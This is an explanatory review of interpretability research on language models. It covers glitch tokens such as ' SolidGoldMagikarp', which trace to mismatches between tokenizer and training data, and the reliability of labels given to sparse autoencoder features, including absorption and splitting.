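The claim that induction heads exist and recur across models has held up, and later work has refined the account of the two-head mechanism. The claim that induction heads drive most in-context learning is well supported only for small attention-only models and remains unresolved for large ones.

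## Why some tokens make language models malfunction

Before a language model is trained, a separate program called a tokenizer fixes the list of tokens the model can read and write. A few of these tokens make models malfunction. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, reported that when asked to repeat the string " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT said "distribute", and that another OpenAI model responded to similar requests with evasions and insults. The strings they found soon became known as glitch tokens.

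Their posts and the work that followed contain four claims about the tokens: they cause failures, they rarely or never appeared in the models' training data, they lie near the centre of the embedding space, and some of them have stable meanings.

### How a username becomes a token

Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which builds the list of tokens from a sample of text. For GPT-2, the list started with the 256 possible bytes, the units in which computers store text. The algorithm then repeatedly merged the most common pair of neighbouring tokens in the sample and added the result to the list as a new token. The finished list has 50,257 tokens, numbered in the order they were added.

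The tokenizer built one username in steps, adding "Nitrome" as entry 42,066, " TheNitrome" as 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" as 42,090 (the leading spaces are part of the tokens). It made each merge because the pair was common in the sample, whether or not it was common anywhere else. The shorter pieces stay on the list, but once " TheNitromeFan" exists, the tokenizer uses " TheNitrome" only when something other than "Fan" follows, which may never happen.

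TheNitromeFan and SolidGoldMagikarp were prolific posters in r/counting, a Reddit forum where members count upwards one post at a time. Willison (2023), in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, traced another token to a user of the same forum with 163,477 posts. A commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* found a GitHub page that listed many of these names, so the tokenizer's sample may have contained the list as well as the posts. Other strings came from an online shop's code, log files of the game Kerbal Space Program, and the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. Three tokens apparently came from an ice-cream chain's promotion in Puzzle & Dragons.

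The model is then trained on text that may differ from the text used to build the vocabulary. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the training text for GPT models was more carefully selected and left out many of the sources of these strings. Tokens from the missing sources stay in the vocabulary, but the model isn't trained on them.

OpenAI's data isn't public, but the tokenizer data is public for StarCoder2, an open model for writing code. Land and Bartolo, of the AI company Cohere, searched it for *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) and found that a single document could create a token. Several under-trained tokens came from one file that repeated a long string of run-together Latin to illustrate Java variable names. Another file, a list of solutions to a word game, added Swiss German words such as "Ostschwizertütsch" to the vocabulary.

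### Finding tokens that models could not repeat

While developing a method for generating prompts that lead a model to a chosen output, Rumbelow and Watkins grouped token embeddings into clusters and looked up the token nearest to each cluster's centre. The clusters mostly made sense, but the same few odd strings kept appearing as the nearest tokens, even though they usually didn't belong to those clusters.

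Rumbelow and Watkins found little about the strings in a web search, so they asked ChatGPT about them and got nonsense. They then switched to davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, because they could set its temperature to zero. At that setting a model always picks its highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should always give the same answer, but with these tokens it often didn't. When asked to repeat " guiActiveUn", the model answered "You are not a robot" about half the time and "You are a banana" the rest. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that several answers had almost equal scores and that tiny rounding errors determined which one the model gave.

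To find more such tokens, they asked davinci-instruct-beta to repeat all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. This left a few thousand candidates, which they gave to ChatGPT in lists of 50. Of the 374 tokens that remained, they called about 133 "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". The second group included fragments such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website".

Rumbelow and Watkins found the tokens in January 2023, but others were already discussing the problem publicly before their first post appeared. In *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), a Twitter thread from 2 February, one user suggested trying to make GPT-3 repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp". Another reported that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 reliably output "distribute" while text-davinci-002 output "disperse", and used such outputs to work out which models were related.

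The follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023), included baselines because a model that fails to repeat a string might just be bad at repeating things. The prompt gave three examples of a string followed by its copy, then a new string to copy. The open models tested were GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that uses GPT-2's tokenizer, and two sizes of GPT-2.

| Model | Anomalous tokens repeated (of 85) | English words (of 100) | Nonsense strings (of 100) |
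|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 18 (21%) | 82 | 89 |
| GPT-2 XL | 43 (51%) | 98 | 94 |
| GPT-J | 17 (20%) | 100 | 100 |

GPT-J copied every nonsense string, so unfamiliar text alone doesn't cause the failure. The model receives a nonsense string as several familiar tokens, but it receives " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a single token that may never have appeared in its training data. The open models' failures were also less bizarre than GPT-3's, mostly apologies or evasive replies, although GPT-2 XL occasionally claimed to be the most powerful being in the world.

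### What training does to a token it never meets

Each token has an input embedding, which the model looks up when it reads the token, and an output embedding, which is the row of the final matrix that produces the token's logit. Some models, including GPT-2, use one "tied" matrix for both, while others keep two separate matrices.

If a token never appears in the training text, the model never looks up its input embedding during training. The embedding keeps its random starting values unless weight decay shrinks it a little at each step until it is close to zero. When the token later appears in a prompt, the model's input for it is therefore either random or close to zero.

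The output embedding does change, because every token gets a logit at every step. With ordinary gradient descent, the change for a token i that isn't the right answer is

change in wᵢ = −η × pᵢ × x

Here wᵢ is the output embedding of token i, η is the step size, pᵢ is the probability the model gave the token, and x is the final activation. If a token is never the correct next token, every step pushes wᵢ away from x. Training pushes the embeddings of all such tokens in much the same direction, and the model eventually gives them very low logits for any prompt.

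Asking a model to repeat a glitch token tests both weaknesses, since the model has to recognise the token and then produce it. A commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* pointed out a further problem with tying the input and output embeddings. Training on the output side shapes the shared vector to keep the model from producing the token, and the model then has to use that same vector as if it represented the token's meaning.

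### Testing for under-training from the weights

Land and Bartolo turned this reasoning into a test that needs no training data. For models with separate matrices, they measured the length of each input embedding and took the shortest as the most suspicious. For tied models, they used the shared direction of the output embeddings:

1. Choose some tokens that the model certainly never trained on, such as reserved entries with no text assigned to them.
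2. Average their output embeddings to get a reference vector, u.
3. For every token, calculate the cosine distance from u, which is 1 − (wᵢ · u) ÷ (|wᵢ| |u|).
4. Rank the tokens, starting with the smallest distance.

In two dimensions, let u be (−1, 0). A token at (−0.9, 0.1) is a suspect because it points in almost the same direction as u, with a cosine distance of 0.006. A token at (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine distance of 1.6 from u, so it isn't a suspect.

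The ranking only produces candidates, so Land and Bartolo tested the top 2 per cent by prompting. Their prompts repeated the token in a pattern that would make any normal token very likely to come next. They confirmed a candidate as under-trained if its probability always stayed below 1 per cent.

Land and Bartolo could check the whole method on OLMo v1.7, an open model, because its developers supplied counts of how often each token occurred in training. The indicators followed those counts closely, even for common tokens. They also ran the prompting test on nearly the entire vocabulary. Of 49,575 tokens, 191 failed, and 175 of those were among the 993 top candidates (the paper's results table gives 178). Only 16 of the more than 48,000 other tokens failed, so the weights predicted the behaviour very well.

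The full study covered 24 open models. The table shows half of them.

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed / tested | Hit rate | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 / 999 | 6.7% | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 / 999 | 20.0% | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 / 993 | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 / 993 | 17.9% | 0.35% |
| Llama 2 70B | 32,000 | 32 / 639 | 5.0% | 0.10% |
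| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 / 2,540 | 21.9% | 0.43% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 / 2,966 | 82.6% | 1.62% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 / 5,117 | 61.8% | 1.23% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 / 5,117 | 15.6% | 0.31% |
| Command R+ | 255,029 | 75 / 5,012 | 1.5% | 0.03% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 49,152 | 128 / 968 | 13.2% | 0.26% |
| Jamba v0.1 | 65,536 | 6 / 1,280 | 0.5% | 0.01% |

Every model Land and Bartolo tested had such tokens, which typically made up 0.1 to 1 per cent of the vocabulary, though several models fell outside that range.

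Three of the rows give the best evidence that a mismatch between the two collections of text is responsible. GPT-NeoX and its tokenizer were both trained on a dataset called the Pile, and the model had ten confirmed tokens. GPT-J was also trained on the Pile but used GPT-2's tokenizer, and it had 200. OLMo used GPT-NeoX's tokenizer but was trained on other data, and it had 178. These models differ in other ways too, but compared with GPT-NeoX, the number was higher by about as much with a different tokenizer as with different training data.

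" SolidGoldMagikarp" was among the confirmed tokens in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, whose tokenizer created it. So a string can be a glitch token in one model and pass the same test in another with an identical vocabulary. Gemma 2B and 7B also share a tokenizer, but 2B had four times as many confirmed tokens as 7B.

An amateur count agrees with these results. *Glitch token catalog almost a full clear* looked up GPT-2's tokens in OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. Most of the known glitch tokens were rare there, and most of the rarest tokens its author tried behaved as glitch tokens. There were exceptions, and an imitation of the dataset can't show for certain what OpenAI's models were trained on.

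### Bytes, leftovers and faulty settings

Missing text isn't the only cause. Land and Bartolo found several others in the way people build tokenizers:

- Some bytes, including the last 11 of the 256, never occur in the standard encoding of text (UTF-8). Many vocabularies include them anyway.
- Merging leaves fragments behind. Llama 2 has a token " gepublic", which survives only as a piece of the Dutch word "gepubliceerd".
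- Some tokens are unreachable, because the tokenizer never produces them from any text. Cohere's Command R models had more than 1,400 emoji tokens that somebody had added by hand and that were all clearly untrained.
- The GPT-4 tokenizer lets a token begin with a punctuation mark. This created "$PostalCodesNL", which a single space in front can split into different pieces.

The confirmed counts leave out unreachable tokens and partial characters because Land and Bartolo couldn't build prompts for them automatically, so the true number of untrained entries is higher than the table shows.

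Leftover fragments also seem to account for many of the tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins originally listed. *A new class of glitch tokens BPE subtoken artifacts BSA* describes these fragments as a separate class, and its author claims to have found the source of almost every token on that list.

### The centre of the embedding space

Rumbelow and Watkins first thought the odd tokens were those closest to the origin, the point where every coordinate is zero. They dropped this idea and proposed that many of these tokens lay closest to the centroid, the average position of all 50,257 tokens. That would explain how they had found the tokens, since a point in the middle of a cloud is fairly near the centre of every cluster in it. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* checked three models.

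| Model | Closest token to the centroid | Average distance | Farthest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | " externalToEVA" (1.53) | 3.39 | "SPONSORED" (5.57) |
| GPT-2 XL | "'re" (1.10) | 1.84 | "rawdownload" (3.34) |
| GPT-J | " attRot" (0.06) | 1.00 | an unprintable character (1.31) |

The claim that anomalous tokens lie near the centroid held for GPT-2 Small and GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL the pattern was reversed, with ordinary words such as " It" and " That" near the centroid and the anomalous tokens far from it. Rumbelow and Watkins reported this within days of the first post. They didn't discuss an exception in their GPT-2 Small data, where four of the tokens they had listed as anomalous, including "soDeliveryDate" and "natureconservancy", are among the 20 farthest from the centroid.

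In all three models, many anomalous tokens lie close to one another, wherever the group is. The account of training given above predicts this for tied models, because training pushes every untrained token the same way. In GPT-J, which has separate matrices, the anomalous tokens are probably in the middle only because their input embeddings stayed small. If so, Rumbelow and Watkins gave up their first idea too soon. They had been working in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 Small. Land and Bartolo's test for untied models searches for tokens near the origin.

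The position might also explain why models can't say the tokens. *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random* starts from the fact that a logit is a weighted sum. If one token's output embedding is an average of others,

w₀ = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ, with positive weights a that add up to 1,

then its logit is the same average of their logits. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the token never comes out on top. The author drew three million random directions and recorded which of GPT-J's embeddings scored highest in each. Only 510 of the 50,257 tokens never won, and they included 85 of the 133 "truly weird" ones. With random embeddings in place of GPT-J's, every token won at least 16 times.

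Despite the striking overlap, 72 of the first 93 tokens in the vocabulary also never won. Those are letters, digits and common punctuation, which language models print all the time. The proof is also about output embeddings, while the experiment seems to have used GPT-J's separate input embeddings. The experiment confirms that the odd tokens' embeddings are in an unusual place, but doesn't show that this is why the model can't produce them.

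*A mechanistic explanation for SolidGoldMagikarp-like tokens* applied the idea to GPT-2, where one matrix does both jobs. It called a token "hard-to-speak" if some other token scores higher even when the activation points straight at the first one, and "unspeakable" if no activation gives it the highest score. In GPT-2 XL, it listed 33 printable hard-to-speak tokens and found that four of them were unspeakable. Its author then noticed a missing term in the calculation and raised the number of unspeakable tokens from four to all 33. The distinction is useful, but the counts aren't reliable because a later notice at the top of the post warns of a bug in the code and says that there are probably fewer unspeakable tokens than reported.

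### Two definitions of a glitch token

Land and Bartolo looked for tokens that a model hasn't learned, whereas GlitchHunter, GlitchProber and GlitchMiner, all from 2024, count a token as a glitch token if a model fails at simple tasks with it, such as repeating it. To choose which tokens to test, GlitchHunter looks for dense clusters of embeddings, whether or not they are in the middle, GlitchProber trains a probe, and GlitchMiner uses gradients to search for tokens that leave the model most uncertain about what comes next. *AnomaLLMy* (2024) deals with models such as GPT-4, which people can reach only through an online interface and whose embeddings are not public.

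The two definitions agree on tokens such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J but disagree on others. Jamba's marker for the start of a text clearly occurred in its training data, yet the model gave it a probability of about one in a hundred million in the repetition test, perhaps because it only ever has to read that marker. Land and Bartolo mention models that recognise a foreign word and reply with its English translation. A behavioural test would count both cases as failures, although neither involves an unlearned token.

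Unreachable tokens, by contrast, are completely untrained, but ordinary text never contains them, so nobody will trigger them by accident. The "merely confused" tokens are harder to classify. When a model responds to "bsite" with "website", the fragment may have rarely appeared by itself in training, but the model has obviously learned which word it belongs to.

The behavioural definition is more practical for somebody protecting a working product. But it can't support the claim that under-training causes the failures, because testing that claim requires a measure of training that doesn't depend on the failures, such as OLMo's token counts.

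### Newer models, newer tokens

On 14 February 2023, ChatGPT stopped malfunctioning on the original tokens, and most people assumed that OpenAI had fixed the problem because of the publicity. *′ petertodd’’s last stand*, a later post in the same line of research, casts doubt on that explanation.

New tokenizers removed most of the old problem strings and added others. *SmartyHeaderCode* reported that the known tokens no longer caused the same failures in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but listed new ones that did. In June 2023, Willison described GPT-4 still misreading one old string, " davidjl", as "jndl" or "JDL". Land and Bartolo found that all OpenAI models before GPT-4o mishandled many of the under-trained tokens they had identified in open models with the same tokenizer. GPT-4o had a new vocabulary and new problem tokens, several of them apparently from Chinese advertisements. Some candidate tokens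 caused failures in Anthropic's Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models, which seem to use a different tokenizer.

New models still had the problem in January 2025. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) relayed the results of a search through the vocabulary of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When asked to repeat " Nameeee", the models treated it sometimes as an emoji and sometimes as a mathematical expression. These are only examples from one developer's models, so they are weak evidence of how common such tokens are in the models of 2026. The remedy is well understood. Land and Bartolo recommend building the tokenizer from text that resembles the training data, and checking for unreachable and under-trained tokens before the main training run.

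### Do some of the tokens mean something?

The token " petertodd" produced the most dramatic answers. When asked to repeat it, davinci-instruct-beta once spelled out, letter by letter, that nothing is fair in this world of madness. *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* collected many more completions and argued that they had consistent themes. With one prompt, the model most often replaced the token with "tyrant", "antagonist", "entitlement" and "neoliberalism". Another token, " Leilan", prompted completions about goddesses and motherly protectors.

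The tokens for Peter Todd and Leilan may have received some training. Peter Todd is a Bitcoin developer with a website and a share of online controversies, and Leilan is a character in Puzzle & Dragons who also appears in fan fiction. A colleague of Rumbelow and Watkins thought that Todd's site was definitely in GPT's training data. If a name appeared a few times in heated arguments or in stories about dragons, the model could well have learned a vague association with it.

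Recurring words don't prove even that much. Rumbelow and Watkins estimated that the string " newcom" appeared in about 15 per cent of davinci-instruct-beta's completions across 133 different tokens, and it can hardly be what all those tokens mean. The model seems to have had default responses to input it couldn't interpret, and "tyrant" might be another one. A fair test would be to ask the model the same questions with random embeddings in place of " petertodd" and see whether the themes disappeared.

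Results from other models are weak and don't match well. *Exploring the petertodd Leilan duality in GPT-2 and GPT-J* describes GPT-2's " petertodd" as a strong-willed male ruler who protects others, which is quite different from a tyrant. That description also appears to be a chatbot's summary of the outputs. In GPT-J, the tokens nearest to " petertodd" are fairly innocuous. OpenAI never published the weights of davinci-instruct-beta, the model that gave the original answers, and has since withdrawn it, so nobody can now run the missing control on it.

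Later work supports the claims that glitch tokens make models fail and that most of these tokens are under-trained. It has refined the claim that they lie near the centre of the embedding space. Whether some of them carry stable meanings remains unresolved.

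## What early sparse autoencoder features were said to mean

The argument about " petertodd" was over what a single token means to a language model. Researchers faced the same question on a much larger scale with sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into thousands of units. They tried to give each unit a label, such as "legal terms". The first papers reported that these units were easier to label than neurons. Later researchers checked whether each unit's behavior matched its label.

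### More features than dimensions

Researchers designed sparse autoencoders to undo superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap. The overlap does little harm when few features are active at once.

Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Each feature can be read by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction and replacing any negative result with zero.

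| Features present | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature's reading is exact when only that feature is present, but two features weaken each other's readings, and all three together cancel out. Superposition therefore works only if most features are absent most of the time. Researchers can also use this sparsity to find the features, by looking for a set of directions that lets them rebuild every activation from just a few directions at a time.

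### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. Its encoder decides how strongly each latent fires. Its decoder multiplies each latent's direction by that strength and adds up the results:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₙfₙ

Here x is the original activation and x̂ the reconstruction. M and b are learned weights, cᵢ is the strength of latent i, and fᵢ is its direction. Training minimises

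loss = |x − x̂|² + α(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on active latents. A larger α gives fewer active latents and a less accurate reconstruction. Each direction has a fixed length of 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by using longer directions and smaller strengths.

This loss has no term for meaning. After training, a person or another model labels a latent based on the texts that make it fire.

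### The first results

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture tested sparse autoencoders on toy data. They built the activations from known features that they had chosen, and the autoencoder recovered those features. This was good evidence that the method works when activations are sums of a few features, but it couldn't show that a language model's activations have that structure.

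Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied sparse autoencoders to two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They claimed that the latents were easier to interpret than the units other methods produce, and that some responded to only one thing. Examples included latents for apostrophes, full stops, the word "the" and line breaks.

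They also gave two reasons for caution. Replacing the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's copy raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40, so the latents had missed some of what the model uses. Accuracy and sparsity also traded off smoothly as they varied α, with no setting clearly right, which they took as some evidence that there may be no single correct way to split up the activations.

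A few weeks later, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which split the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 latents, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. They conjectured that a large enough autoencoder might find a set of "true features". Neel Nanda soon released an open replication on another one-layer model. He too found many readable latents, but he also found a large group that fired very rarely and had encoder weights pointing in almost the same direction.

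### How one model labels and another predicts

Nobody can check thousands of labels by hand. Cunningham and colleagues used an automated score that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had introduced for neurons earlier in 2023. For each latent, the procedure was:

1. Run the model on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens each and record how strongly the latent fires on every token.
2. Take the 20 fragments with the strongest activations, show five of them to GPT-4, and ask it for a label.
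3. Give GPT-3.5 the label and ten other fragments, five with strong activations and five chosen at random, and ask it to predict the latent's activation on every token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predictions and the real activations. This is the score.

Cunningham and colleagues listed the first five latents from layer 1. Their order in the autoencoder is arbitrary, so these are not hand-picked successes.

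| GPT-4's label (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of individual names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with "w" | 0.55 |
| The number "5", and more weakly personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |

The average is 0.31, and the second label is worse than no label. The highest-scoring label describes a latent that responds to at least two unrelated things, which is the problem autoencoders were supposed to solve.

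The claim was relative, however. The team compared the scores of 150 latents with those of 150 units from each of several alternatives, including individual dimensions of the residual stream (the nearest thing it has to neurons), random directions, and directions found by two statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. In the early layers of Pythia-70M, the latents scored far higher than all the alternatives. By layer 4 they were about level with independent component analysis, and in the last layer they were barely ahead. In the MLP layers, many latents scored better than the neurons, but many others never fired. In an autoencoder with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score.

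Mixing strong and random fragments makes the prediction easier, because strongly activating fragments tend to stand out. When Cunningham and colleagues used only random fragments, the scores fell considerably, although the latents still beat the alternatives. They pointed out that ten fragments contain only 640 tokens, in which most latents will hardly fire, so random fragments probably make labels look worse than they are. But the scores would also fall if the labels described only the strongest activations, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. The ranking of the methods is therefore more secure than any particular label. However, the comparison didn't include a control network with random weights, and this omission later turned out to matter.

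### How a wrong label gets a high score

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the labels that Bills and colleagues had produced for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Those labels were scored on five strong fragments and five random ones, the same method used for latents, so a flaw in the score affects latents too.

They sampled 300 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, the top 0.6 per cent. For each one, they wrote sentences containing words that fit the label and collected other sentences in which the neuron fired. On average, a neuron fired on only 64 per cent of the words that fit its label, and only 50 per cent of the words it fired on fit the label. A neuron labelled "days of the week", for instance, fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Among these 300 neurons, those with higher scores didn't have more accurate labels.

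Their explanation is simple. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score reveals the mistake only if one of the random fragments contains "2001". If a share n of all fragments contain it, the chance of that is

1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

When n is one in a thousand, the mistake goes unnoticed 99.5 per cent of the time. The strong fragments don't help catch it, because they all contain "2000".

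The error rates for neurons may not carry over to latents, which are meant to be more specific. But Cunningham and colleagues' best example has the same weakness. Their apostrophe latent responds most strongly to apostrophes but doesn't fire on all of them. A second latent covers words like "we'll" and a third covers words like "don't". Someone who saw only the first latent's strongest activations would probably label it "apostrophes" and expect it to fire on "don't".

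### "Starts with S", except for "short"

In that case the exceptions follow a pattern, so a better label could cover them. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found exceptions that look arbitrary. The task was to name the first letter of a word, so the correct answer was known. Given a prompt ending in "dog has the first letter:", the model should answer D. Most of the autoencoders came from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models.

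Researchers trained a linear probe on the model's activations for each letter and found the latent that best matched it. No autoencoder's latents did as well as the probes. When few latents were active at a time, the letter latents rarely fired on a wrong word but missed many right ones. With many active, they caught more right words but also fired on more wrong ones.

One latent in layer 3 looked like a detector for words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines how often it is right when it fires with how many S-words it fires on, was 0.81. But it didn't fire on "short". A latent that responds to variants of "short" fired instead. Its direction has a small component along the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as large as the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of "starts with S".

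Removing the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for S over the other letters. The effect was no longer significant when Chanin and colleagues first took the "starts with S" component out of the latent's direction. They call this absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one.

They also proved that the sparsity penalty rewards absorption. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and h the direction for "short". The word "short" has both features, so the autoencoder has to rebuild s + h. Suppose the general latent fires at 1 − δ instead of 1, and the specific latent's direction becomes h + δs. The reconstruction is still perfect:

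(1 − δ)s + (h + δs) = s + h

The total strength, which the loss penalises, is (1 − δ) + 1 = 2 − δ. It falls from 2 without absorption to 1 with full absorption, when the general latent doesn't fire on "short". The proof lets the specific latent's direction grow longer. If its length stayed at 1, the latent would have to fire at about 1.41, which is still less than 2.

An experiment with four artificial features agreed with the proof. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they appeared independently, but absorption occurred when one appeared only together with another. When the general feature varied in strength, its latent sometimes still fired, but at around 0.2 instead of 1.

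Absorption of this kind needs an encoder that differs from the decoder, because the general latent has to stay inactive on "short" while its decoder direction stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues mainly used one matrix for both, so the proof doesn't cover those autoencoders, but it does apply to designs with separate matrices, which became standard. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in those with more latents or fewer active at once. Their count is probably too low, since it includes only cases where the general latent is inactive and one other latent clearly activates in its place.

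Researchers still use the first-letter test. *Tree SAE* (2026) treats a latent as representing a letter if its F1 score is above 0.4. This standard is lenient, because a latent that fires on just over a quarter of the words starting with that letter would pass if it never fired on other words.

### Splitting and the search for basic units

A general latent can also split visibly into several specific ones. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a code that turns files into strings of ordinary characters. In a larger autoencoder, it split into one latent for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words starting with "L" and with "l", which does little harm because each has a clear label and together they cover the letter. Splitting can even help. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for "bank" that splits into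 one for investment banks and one for river banks, though the original latent might equally become one for the word in any context.

Splitting is a bigger problem for the conjecture about "true features". If the number of latents determines what they represent, it is hard to argue that any one set contains the model's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using eight autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, and two from Gemma Scope.

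Researchers inserted latents from larger sparse autoencoders into smaller ones. Latents that improved the reconstruction added information the smaller autoencoder lacked, while those that made it worse duplicated information already there. They found both kinds, and the first kind showed that the smaller autoencoders were incomplete.

They also found that some latents in the larger autoencoders resembled several latents in a smaller one. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough, but a blue square then activates two. With nine latents, one for each combination, it activates only one, so the sparsity penalty is lower.

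Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the latent directions of the first. It split a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This shows that the Einstein latent isn't a basic unit, though the label may still be accurate, since the latent may well fire whenever the text is about Einstein. The parts are no more likely to be basic, because the second autoencoder also has a sparsity penalty. Leask and colleagues advise choosing whatever autoencoder size suits the task. Barez and colleagues report that even at a fixed size, often fewer than half of the latents stay the same when researchers train again with a different random seed.

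### Latents that miss similar text

The first-letter test covers only 26 concepts. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) developed a test that works for any latent and doesn't depend on the latent's label. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts on which a latent had fired and asked it to write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

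They sampled 10,000 latents from a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about a million. Of the 2,061 they could test, 1,347 had scored at least 0.9 on a newer form of automated labelling. Among these well-labelled latents, 82 (6 per cent) fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 (2 per cent) fired on at most a fifth.

The new texts might have been poor imitations, so people compared them with the originals without knowing which were which. They rated 79 per cent of the texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 per cent of the texts that had activated it. The failures were therefore mostly due to the latents rather than to poor imitation.

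Most well-labelled latents passed this test comfortably, a better result than one would expect from the neuron labels. But Tian and colleagues had excluded almost four fifths of their sample, because the latents fired too rarely or didn't fire reliably on shortened versions of their own examples. The excluded latents may well be less reliable. Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

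Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found much lower rates using paraphrases. They studied TopK autoencoders, which keep the k latents with the highest scores for each activation and set the rest to zero, instead of using a sparsity penalty. They trained these on GPT-2 with different numbers of latents and values of k, and measured how often a latent that fired on a text also fired on its paraphrase. The table gives averages for the rarer latents, those active between 0.5 and 5 per cent of the time.

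| Setting | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents allowed to fire (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Latents in total (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

The number of latents allowed to fire, k, mattered much more than the total number of latents. A larger k admits latents that barely rank high enough to fire, and a small change of wording can drop them below the cutoff. In one case, a latent ranked 128th, the last place allowed to fire, fell to 155th after a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content. On a larger set of held-out texts, the rarer latents in the largest autoencoder still fired after a paraphrase only 47 per cent of the time. Extra training to keep them above the cutoff raised this to 56 per cent. The same training helped slightly in a Qwen model and not at all in a Gemma model.

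These results seem to contradict those of Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity fell with the total number of latents and rose slightly with the number active. But the two tests differ a great deal. Huang, Jiang and colleagues averaged the activations over a whole text before testing, whereas Tian and colleagues looked at single tokens. The "rare" latents in Huang and Jiang's test were also fairly common by comparison, since the average latent in Tian's million-latent autoencoder fires on about 0.01 per cent of tokens. And a paraphrase can remove the word a latent responds to, in which case the latent should not fire. The 47 per cent is therefore best read as a warning about the effect of wording, and Tian's 6 per cent as the better estimate of how often a good-looking label misleads.

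### Labels that passed causal tests

Like a probe, a latent can pick up information that the model doesn't use. Barez and colleagues suggest checking that removing the latent removes its concept from the model's responses, that activating it alone produces the concept, and that its effects are limited to that concept.

Cunningham and colleagues' apostrophe latent roughly passes the first check. When they removed it, the logit for "s", the usual next token after an apostrophe in words like "let's", fell the most. About 12,000 other logits also fell, mostly by small amounts. Another latent, in the last layer, fires on text inside brackets. When the team applied the model's final matrix to its direction, the top tokens were all closing brackets. This fits the label, but the calculation uses only the weights and doesn't test what happens when the latent is removed.

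They also ran a larger patching experiment on sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". They replaced the strengths of some latents with those from a version of the sentence that had "Vanessa" in place of "Bob". Swapping a few latents shifted the model's predictions towards those for the new sentence more than swapping the same number of principal components did. This is good evidence that latents are useful for changing a model's behaviour. The experiment didn't test the latents' labels, because the team chose latents by their effect and didn't need to know what they meant.

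In the first-letter experiments, the label "short" correctly describes when the latent fires, but it omits that the latent also provides the model with information about which letter the word begins with.

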